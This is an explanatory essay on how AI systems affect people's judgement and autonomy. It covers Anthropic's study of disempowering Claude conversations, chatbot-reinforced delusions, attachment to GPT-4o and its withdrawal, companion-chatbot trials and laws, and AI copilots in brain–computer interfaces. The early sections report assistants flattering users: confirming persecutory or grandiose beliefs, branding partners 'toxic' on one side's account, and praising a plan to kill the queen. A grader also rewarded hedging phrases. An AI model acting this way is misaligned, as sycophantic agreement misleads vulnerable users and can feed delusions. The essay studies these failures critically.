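In conversations about beliefs, Claude more often agreed too readily with users' suspicions than made things up. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, which neither the user nor Claude could check. In the worst cases, users described being followed or having a divine mission, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate because users built on each agreement. Conversations about value judgements escalated less. Users asked repeatedly whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and Claude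 called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side.

Some of those partners may have been abusive, and a user in danger may need to be told so directly. The ratings for value judgements measure how far the user lets the assistant decide, whether or not its judgement is correct. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the advice was bad.

Anthropic stresses that users asked for all this and usually accepted it without argument, and so gave up their judgement voluntarily. This is fair to a point, as McGee's choice to look for his phone was also his own. But a person in an acute crisis is less free to choose than "voluntarily" suggests, and the company decides whether its assistant responds to a request for a verdict by giving one or by asking a question.

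### Why approval is a poor guide for training

Users of Claude can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting their actions. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations above average. Someone who believes a false story about his family and is grateful to have learned it has no reason to complain. Asking for ratings a month later would identify some messages that users regretted, but few of these false beliefs.

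Companies use human preferences to train their models. In a common method, people compare answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Training then rewards the assistant for answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer agreement to accuracy, this can teach the assistant sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

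Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model at Anthropic, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the answers it scored highest. Disempowering answers were about as common among those selected as in the whole set. The preference model had not simply reproduced the preference suggested by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did not reduce the problem either. The measure was noisy, because the model that graded the answers sometimes rated identical advice differently if one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training an assistant to do well on this measure might only teach it to add such phrases.

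Thumbs-up ratings on disempowering conversations do not prove that users like being disempowered. Few conversations get a rating, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. They may have liked the warmth or speed of the replies. But the ratings do show that high approval is not evidence that advice has served people well.

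Training aimed at sycophancy can reduce it. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% in conversations where users pushed back and 9% in the others. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems that included such pushback, and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In those about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic doesn't claim that this training caused the whole improvement, because other things had also changed between the two models.

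The finding about pushback also makes the earlier ratings harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues treated users who argue back as still thinking independently, which is sometimes true, but a user may also be arguing until the assistant gives in.

### Why the rate rose

In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at their release, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause.

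Personal topics became more common over the year, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rate also went up within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave feedback.

Better models could also have raised the rate without any change in the advice. Suppose 100 users leave feedback, 40 of them because Claude made a simple mistake and 4 after conversations with potential for disempowerment. If a new model halves the simple mistakes, only 80 users leave feedback, and the same 4 conversations make up 5% of those with feedback instead of 4%. Sharma and colleagues can't say how much each explanation contributed. A random sample of all conversations each month would have avoided this problem, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

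### A company studying its own assistant

Two of the four researchers work outside Anthropic, but the company owns the assistant, the data and the tool. It has an interest in a low rate, and a small change in the definition of "severe" would change the rate a lot. However, Anthropic published unflattering findings, including the rise and the ratings, and the researchers released their instructions so that other companies could apply them. Another concern is that one Claude model judged conversations with others. If the models share a bias, such as treating a certain style of agreement as reasonable, the judging model will not detect it.

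Rating conversations one at a time also hides patterns across them. If a man asks about his marriage in 40 separate chats, each chat may get a mild rating even if he has stopped making any decisions about the marriage himself.

The largest gap is the lack of a comparison with advice from people. Friends also hear one side of a quarrel and tend to take it, and even physicians defer to bad advice, whether it comes from people or AI. A rate of 1 in 2,100 might be worse than the rate for advice from friends, or much better. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people who face a real decision to discuss it with an assistant, with a friend or with nobody, then asking them six months later whether they stand by what they did.

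Some experiments come close to this. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair conflicts with others. They also cite randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The conflict research is better evidence that flattery changes what people do, while the Claude study gives a better idea of what happens in ordinary use.

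In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. According to Anthropic's summary, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters, and they usually adapted what Claude produced, which is consistent with verbatim scripts being unusual. An Oxford group found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it disagreed or refused. The third group, METR, studied how much time programmers save.

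None of the three set out to check the disempowerment rates, and none could read the conversations. They depended on the same tool, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's guidance for these researchers, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), warns that the tool's descriptions of groups sometimes "assume the worst" and can't establish how common a harm is. To measure that, it recommends fixed categories with a "nothing notable" option. Sharma and colleagues used such categories for their main rates, so the warning applies less to those rates than to their account of what happened in the conversations, including the finding that agreement was the most common way of distorting beliefs.

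### Delusions formed with a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the queen. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films, and wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919. In the preceding weeks he had discussed the plan with "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. An assessment after his arrest found he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

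In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) calls such cases distributed delusions, false beliefs that take shape across a person and an AI system. The idea builds on Clark and Chalmers's example of Otto and his notebook, though Osler treats the sharing of thought between people and tools as a matter of degree. In the simpler version, the system introduces the error. If Otto kept his memories in a chatbot and it listed a nonexistent museum among his favourites, he would "remember" a place he had never visited. In Chail's case, the false belief was his own, and the chatbot helped him keep it and add to it.

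Osler argues that a chatbot can do this better than a notebook because it is both a tool and something like a companion. People rely on one another to check what is real. For example, someone who hears ringing may ask her partner whether he hears it too, and suspect her own ears if he doesn't. A chatbot seems to offer the same kind of check, but it usually starts from the user's account and can't observe the situation independently. Chail's chatbot seemed to give him a second opinion but largely repeated his own.

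An assistant's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons correctly. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is sabotaging her, and assumes that an assistant is three times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. If it agrees, she should raise her estimate to 25%. If she treats the next two agreements as fresh evidence, she reaches 50% and then 75%. But if the assistant would have agreed in any case, her estimate should still be 10%. Her only mistake was about the assistant. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) makes a similar argument about perfectly rational users. It also cites almost 300 cases of delusional spirals collected by the Human Line Project, and reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These figures count only known cases, so they don't measure how often chatbots cause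 delusions.

Osler's account is open to the objection that Adams and Aizawa raised against Clark and Chalmers. Chail and Sarai influenced each other, but it doesn't follow that the delusion was partly in the chatbot. Osler replies that readers who reject the theory can still accept that chatbots affect people's grasp of reality. She is right, because the argument about false second opinions works just as well if the delusion was entirely in Chail's head. The theory still draws attention to the whole course of a relationship rather than to single wrong answers.

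The chatbot's causal role is harder to establish. Chail was psychotic and might have gone to Windsor without it. Osler notes that people with delusions often don't act on them and suggests that Sarai's approval may have led Chail to act on his, but she calls this speculative. Nielsen and Osler (2026) are more cautious still in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They argue that "AI psychosis" groups different conditions together, and that people have had delusions about new machines for at least two centuries. They also reject comparisons with *folie à deux*, in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them, because a chatbot doesn't have psychosis.

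They add that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, there might be far more cases, given how many people use them. This counts against a common effect, but a rare one could still exist and would be hard to notice without systematic research, which they point out doesn't yet exist. Osler mentions Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness but came to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that he was trapped in a false reality. His case makes an effect on healthy people conceivable, but we can't tell from it what would have happened to him without those conversations.

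The philosophers Nielsen and Osler think the deeper risk is "existential drift", a gradual change in what a person experiences as real and shared with others. It need not involve psychosis or any particular false belief, so ratings like those of Sharma and colleagues could miss it. This also makes it hard to test, and Nielsen and Osler have not yet said how a researcher could distinguish it from ordinary loneliness or a new set of convictions.

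Newer models may make such cases rarer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, graders criticised OpenAI's older GPT-4o for reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious. Their comments on GPT-5 were mixed. One grader praised it for calming the user down, while another noted that it had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

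Osler doubts that better safeguards will be enough, because a chatbot can check a date or a law but not, for example, whether a user's mother is hiding an inheritance. A less sycophantic assistant can point out that it has heard only one side and ask what the mother would say, but it can't call her to find out, as a family friend could.

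## Emotional attachment to chatbots, and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Someone who regularly turns to a chatbot for comfort also depends on the company that runs it, which can suddenly change or remove it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

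Randomised trials suggest that a warm chatbot makes people more attached to it, but does not improve their well-being over a month or do much measurable harm to the average user. Online posts show that some users are distressed when companies withdraw companion chatbots, but not how many people suffer or for how long. OpenAI was entitled to retire GPT-4o eventually, but it owed attached users notice and help with the change, and it gave them little of either in August 2025.

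### Two removals in six months

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025, the company rolled back an update that had made it excessively flattering. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, most users immediately lost access to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

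After protests, OpenAI reversed the withdrawal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. But only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whatever model the user had selected. Subscribers who paid to have such conversations with GPT-4o could therefore lose access to it partway through one.

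On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and control over tone, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so the 0.1% figure understates how many people would have liked to keep it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites an estimate that 800,000 people were affected.

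OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but its January announcement gave no safety reason for the retirement. The company also kept selling GPT-4o to software developers through its API, which lets other programs use its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access.

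Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o, was still going in October 2026. The Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it.

### What users said they had lost

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that used the #keep4o hashtag in the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another described losing a "partner in my creative business".

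Many users also objected to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief did not follow this pattern. A company could therefore calm much of the protest by temporarily letting users choose between models, but still leave some of them grieving when that choice ends.

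Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Both studies found posts by searching for a campaign's hashtag, so they describe the campaigners and can't show how the typical GPT-4o user felt. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts.

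The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives some idea of how strong such attachments can be. In one study, users of the companion app Replika expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, such as a favourite app or a car, but less than losing a beloved pet. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, its users reacted with more sadness than ChatGPT users did when GPT-5 arrived.

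Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 occasions on which a company changed or ended an AI companion, then analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. They used software to classify the language of each post and three unrelated forums to check for wider trends. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would have done so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough to be compatible with no change.

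The odds of a lonely post rose by 49% more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version, than when it did. The gap then narrowed at a rate that would have closed it in about ten days.

These results measure what communities wrote rather than anyone's health. The software relied on word patterns, so a post accusing a company of "killing" a companion might have counted as suicidal. Most of the changes Do and colleagues selected had already provoked complaints, which probably makes the average disruption look worse than it is.

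### Trials of attachment and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied 981 people using GPT-4o. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

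| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal rather than free topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day with the chatbot | No | Higher | Higher |

The differences between the randomised groups are tiny. They are also less reliable than they look, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the voice versions increased. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can reintroduce the kind of bias that randomisation removes.

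People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels on each measure. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

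In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that professed feelings and tried to build a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

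In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet those with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, each by 6 points. Their emotional health was no better or worse, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

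Some people can fare badly even when the average result doesn't show it. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is based on survey answers and is not a diagnosis, but a small risk can affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

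In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using the chatbot Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Participants who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, whether good or bad.

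Other research has found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests how chatbots encourage attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Longer-term evidence is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion platform Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that continued companionship use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. However, only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and people may turn to a companion because they are already losing touch with their friends.

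Most people in the trials talked for a few minutes a day to a chatbot they had not chosen, whereas a Keep4o supporter may have chosen GPT-4o and confided in it for a year. The trials are therefore better evidence about how attachment begins than about how much an established attachment matters to a person or how losing it affects them.

### Keeping or withdrawing a model can both cause harm

Cole (2026) reports in *Tell Everyone* on a man named Austin who died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. We can't tell from one death what the chatbot caused, but a company has a serious reason to withdraw a model if it suspects the model deepens such reliance.

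Withdrawing a chatbot can hurt the same kind of person. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and some users found the loss highly distressing. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues examined. If a company waits for better evidence before withdrawing a model, the decision gets harder because more people become attached. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety problem.

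### What a provider owes attached users

Lai argues that companies that cultivate companion-like personas must plan for ending them, for instance with archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. Permanent access would be too much to ask, because running an old model costs money, companies fail, and some models should be retired. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, supporters could keep the model indefinitely, but nobody could correct it or withdraw it from people it was harming.

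Notice is much easier to justify because it places little burden on companies. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people who knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. Yet companies gave adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 cases and practical help in 8. Even a failing business can still help its users. When funding collapsed for the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, the company released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions.

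A company may have to withdraw a dangerous model immediately, because two more weeks of notice would prolong users' exposure to it. The company can still offer them help afterwards.

### Should companies prevent attachment?

The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that companies could reduce attachment without losing their users' goodwill. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level. Participants found the cold versions more engaging as the weeks went by. A company that judges its model by users' first impressions will therefore tend to make it warmer than people would want after a month.

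But the coldest version is not necessarily the safest. Of the participants who chose to say goodbye to that version at the end, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavy use was associated with less socialising, more strongly for the neutral voice than for text. Removing claims of human feelings or life experience would make more sense than removing kindness. Companies also have to do this before people become attached, because turning a familiar companion cold also takes it away from them.

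### May adults choose such attachments?

Bye and Kuhlmann object to treating attached users as confused. They argue that institutions should presume that adults can interpret their own experience, and must justify any decision to override their interpretation. When GPT-4o's users described what they had lost, critics often took the descriptions as symptoms of dependency. Bye and Kuhlmann think this is especially unfair to neurodivergent and isolated people, who may have no one to talk to without a chatbot.

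Grief over a chatbot doesn't prove that someone is deluded. The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o named their movement after the model number, so most of them evidently knew they were talking to software. Respect for their choice is a good reason not to ridicule them or forbid the relationship.

This argument is a weaker reason to leave companies alone, and Bye and Kuhlmann themselves accept that simulating care for profit can exploit people. A person can choose freely only if they know what they are choosing, including that the company may withdraw the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that some people want a chatbot more as they like it less, so continued use is also poor evidence of a considered choice. The argument does not extend straightforwardly to children.

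### Matching the reasons to the loss

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call a system that someone reasons with an AI extender. A developer should not withdraw such a system without a reason proportionate to what that person would lose. A user who just preferred GPT-4o's jokes lost little when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025. The creative professional lost a way of working, and a person who used the model to get through panic attacks may have lost support that they could not quickly replace.

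OpenAI's wish to move everyone to a newer model could justify the first of these losses, but not imposing the other two so suddenly, especially since its quick reversal showed that it could keep GPT-4o running. OpenAI had a better case in February 2026, because subscribers had had six more months with the model and two weeks' notice, and could adjust the tone of its successors. But OpenAI's announcement included nothing specifically for people who had relied on GPT-4o for emotional support. A well-documented safety reason could have justified a faster removal, though such a reason would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI continuing to sell the model through the API.

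Taken alone, this principle would protect the most addictive product the most, because its users would lose the most if it were withdrawn. A company therefore also has to weigh the harm of continued use to those users. It has to identify them too, and scanning private conversations for signs of emotional reliance is itself intrusive.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators must also publish and follow a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

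The law adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. The chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break, and the operator must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

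New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis procedure and regular reminders to users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. These reminders may help users who are confused about this, but they would probably have made little difference to people who knew they loved a particular AI model. As passed, neither law requires a company to give notice before withdrawing a companion.

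China goes further to prevent attachment. Its rules on humanlike AI, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence or addiction that damages users' real relationships, and ban virtual partners for minors. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature, reports that at least two major platforms removed all user-made humanlike companions on the day the rules took effect. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, knew the date but had not prepared. That evening she told her companion, Ai Rui, to wait until she got home, and the app replied that it could not send the message because he no longer existed.

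## Brain–computer interfaces: when AI completes a person's movement or sentence

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain signals into words or actions. When a person who has lost her speech uses one to talk, she tries to say a sentence, software estimates what it was, and everyone in the room, including her, hears a single voice. Unlike someone who confides in a chatbot and can scroll back through the conversation, she may have no record of which words were hers.

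Brain signals are noisy, so engineers add AI that estimates what the user is trying to do and helps finish it. In an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, an AI "copilot" raised a paralysed man's rate of hitting targets on a screen by a factor of 3.9 and let him do a robotic-arm task that he could not do alone. He still chose the targets, while the copilot did much of the precise work. Sharing the work this way is riskier in speech, because people use words to refuse, promise and consent, and listeners may take the AI's wrong word as the user's own.

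### From brain signal to action

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes. In electroencephalography (EEG), the electrodes sit on the scalp in a cap. Surgeons can also place them on or in the brain, which gives clearer signals but carries the risks of an operation. A program called a decoder converts the signals into an estimate of what the person is attempting, such as moving a cursor left or making a particular speech sound. Researchers train the decoder on signals recorded while people attempt specific movements or sounds on request.

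An AI assistant can combine the decoder's estimate with other information, such as where the objects on a table are or which words usually follow one another. The device then moves or speaks, and the user sees or hears the result and adjusts. In *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues stress that users change their brain activity in response to the decoder, and that the decoder may also adapt to the user. After months of practice, it makes little sense to credit a good performance to the person or the software alone.

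### The UCLA copilot

The UCLA team tested three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). All four wore an EEG cap. The paralysed man moved a cursor left by attempting to move his left leg, right by attempting to move his right leg, up by attempting to move both, and down by keeping still. The others used their hands and feet.

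People look where they want a cursor to go, and EEG picks up eye movements, so a decoder can seem to detect intentions when it is following the eyes. To prevent this, Lee, Lee and colleagues displayed training instructions such as "left leg" at random places on the screen, so that where participants looked did not reveal which movement they were attempting (*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2024, an early version of the paper).

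In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight small targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The copilot had the positions of all the targets but no information about which one was correct. It used the cursor's position and the decoded movements so far to estimate the probability that the user was heading for each target, then pulled the cursor towards the targets in proportion to those probabilities. It had learned to do this in simulation, with rewards for moving towards the right target.

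Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the paralysed participant's hit rate rose by a factor of 3.9, slightly below the 4.3 in the early version. The other participants roughly doubled their hit rate. Most of the gain came at the end of each movement. Lee and colleagues found no significant change in how long participants took to reach a target, but the median time to settle on it after first touching it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The copilot could not have steered so reliably to the right target without information from the user, so the user still chose the target, though stopping on it was largely the copilot's work.

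In the second task, participants steered a robotic arm over a table of coloured blocks and crosses. The copilot located these with a camera and an object-recognition model, and the arm automatically picked up a block, or put one down on a cross, when it came within 2.54 centimetres of it. Without the copilot, participants had to hold the arm steady over a block to pick it up. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives the number of attempts in which each person moved one block to the correct cross.

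| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man later used the copilot to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order. This took him a median of about six and a half minutes, and 93% of the blocks ended up in the right place.

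The arm's copilot inferred less than its name suggests. It mostly grabbed whichever block the user steered it to, so a user who passed too close to the wrong block could pick it up by accident. In the first four of the paralysed man's seven four-block trials, the software also used the direction he was steering. It picked up the wrong block once and twice failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. Anyone watching would probably have thought the man had made these mistakes.

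The evidence on paralysis comes from one person. Lee and colleagues tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but did not continue because their attempts to move their legs produced too little change in the EEG. Other mental actions, which the team did not test, might have worked for them. The team adds that people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may produce weaker movement signals, although they are among those who need such devices most.

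An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called the study a preliminary proof of concept and said that the AI helped "without taking control away from the user". That fairly describes the cursor task, where the user still had to pick the target. But Lee and colleagues think future copilots that take over more of a movement could reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

### How a language model can change a word

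Speech interfaces usually rely on implanted electrodes, and the best are now accurate enough for conversation. In a 2024 study by Nicholas Card and colleagues, a man with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly used one to produce text with about 97% of the words correct.

A speech decoder is rarely certain of a word. It estimates how well each candidate fits the signal, and a language model supplies the word's prior probability, which is how likely the word is at that point in the conversation before the signal is taken into account. Multiplying the two gives a number proportional to the probability that the user meant that word:

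P(word | signal) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word)

Suppose a nurse asks a patient, "Shall I start?", and the patient tries to say "no". The signal favours "no" over "now" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the language model favours "now" by 0.8 to 0.2.

| Word | Fit with signal | Prior probability | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 27% |
| "now" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 73% |

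The device says "now". The signal would have had to favour "no" by more than four to one to outweigh the language model.

If the prior probabilities are accurate, "now" is the best guess, and patients would mean it in about 73 of 100 such moments. In the other 27, the device would turn a refusal into consent. Language models learn mainly from what people usually say, so a device that relies on one will tend to misrepresent patients with unusual wishes most often.

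Designers can also change the language model's weight by raising the prior to a power, a common method in speech recognition. With a power of one half, "now" is still more likely, at 57%, but with any power below about 0.29 the device says "no". An engineer's setting therefore determines which answer the nurse hears, even though the patient's brain activity is the same.

A language model makes a decoding error more likely to come out as a sensible word, so a nurse may not know to ask again, as they would after a garbled syllable. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that when a system decodes whole words or meanings rather than sounds, the language model may outweigh the evidence from the brain. In *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), He, Siok and Wang note that language models reduce errors but raise the question of "who said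 what".

High accuracy doesn't settle that question, because it can depend on how little a person is allowed to say. He and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which the best participant's error rate was about 3% without a separate language model, but participants were reading aloud from a fixed set of 50 sentences. Such a short list narrows the likely outputs, much as a strong prior does.

### Control and ownership of synthetic speech

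Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish several kinds of control. Executory control is control over whether the device acts and for what purpose. A user lacks it if the device voices a private thought. Guidance control is the ability to shape an action as it happens, and veto control is the ability to stop it.

For movement, choosing the goal usually matters most. Someone in a brain-controlled wheelchair who wants to cross a room may be glad to let the chair avoid the furniture. When speaking, people often start with only a "hazy intention". A man may know that he wants to disagree with his brother but find the words only as he talks. Since there is no finished sentence for the software to recover, Maslen and Rainey argue that the user needs guidance control over the words as they come, even if this makes the device less efficient.

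Predictive text on a phone, which the user can read as a draft and has to send herself, gives her more protection than continuous synthetic speech, which has no draft.

Maslen and Rainey say that a user owns a sentence the device produces if she would endorse it on reflection, knowing that software had influenced it. She might endorse it because it fits her character, values and beliefs, or for some other reason that she can explain. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for ownership. She may not own an intrusive thought that the device reproduces word for word, but she may be happy to call a sentence hers when the device finishes it better than she would have done.

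This test could make it too easy to attribute the software's words to her. People partly discover what they think by hearing themselves speak, as Maslen and Rainey acknowledge, so she may endorse a sentence only because the device said it first. A device trained on her past remarks will also tend to produce sentences that fit her character, even after she has changed her mind.

Whether a device's speech counts as the user's own is a separate question from whether she is responsible for it. Suppose a user knows that her device sometimes voices stray thoughts, but she leaves it on at a funeral and it voices one that insults the widow. On Maslen and Rainey's account, she may deserve blame for leaving the device on without deserving it for the opinion expressed.

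### When may others hold a user to the words?

Listeners can't tell what a user would endorse on reflection, so they need a more practical rule. A reasonable one is to hold her to words she had a real chance to correct but didn't. She must have heard or read them, had a working way to take them back, and had enough time to use it. In ordinary conversation this is usually enough. If her device generates a promise to lend a friend her car and she says nothing about it for a week, the friend may rely on the promise.

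Consent to surgery, a contract or a confession to the police requires more checking, because someone may act on the words before the user can correct them, and the harm may be permanent. Maslen and Rainey think that checks on a user's wishes should err on the side of caution when the decision is important. One good check is to ask again in a way that reverses the answer. A nurse who hears "now" can ask, "Do you want me to wait?" A patient who meant "no" then has to say "yes", so the device is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

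Doubting the user's words too readily is also harmful. If relatives or doctors can dismiss any inconvenient remark as the software's output, she loses the power to refuse or complain, which is much of what the device was supposed to restore. When they doubt a remark, they should ask her what she meant rather than decide for her.

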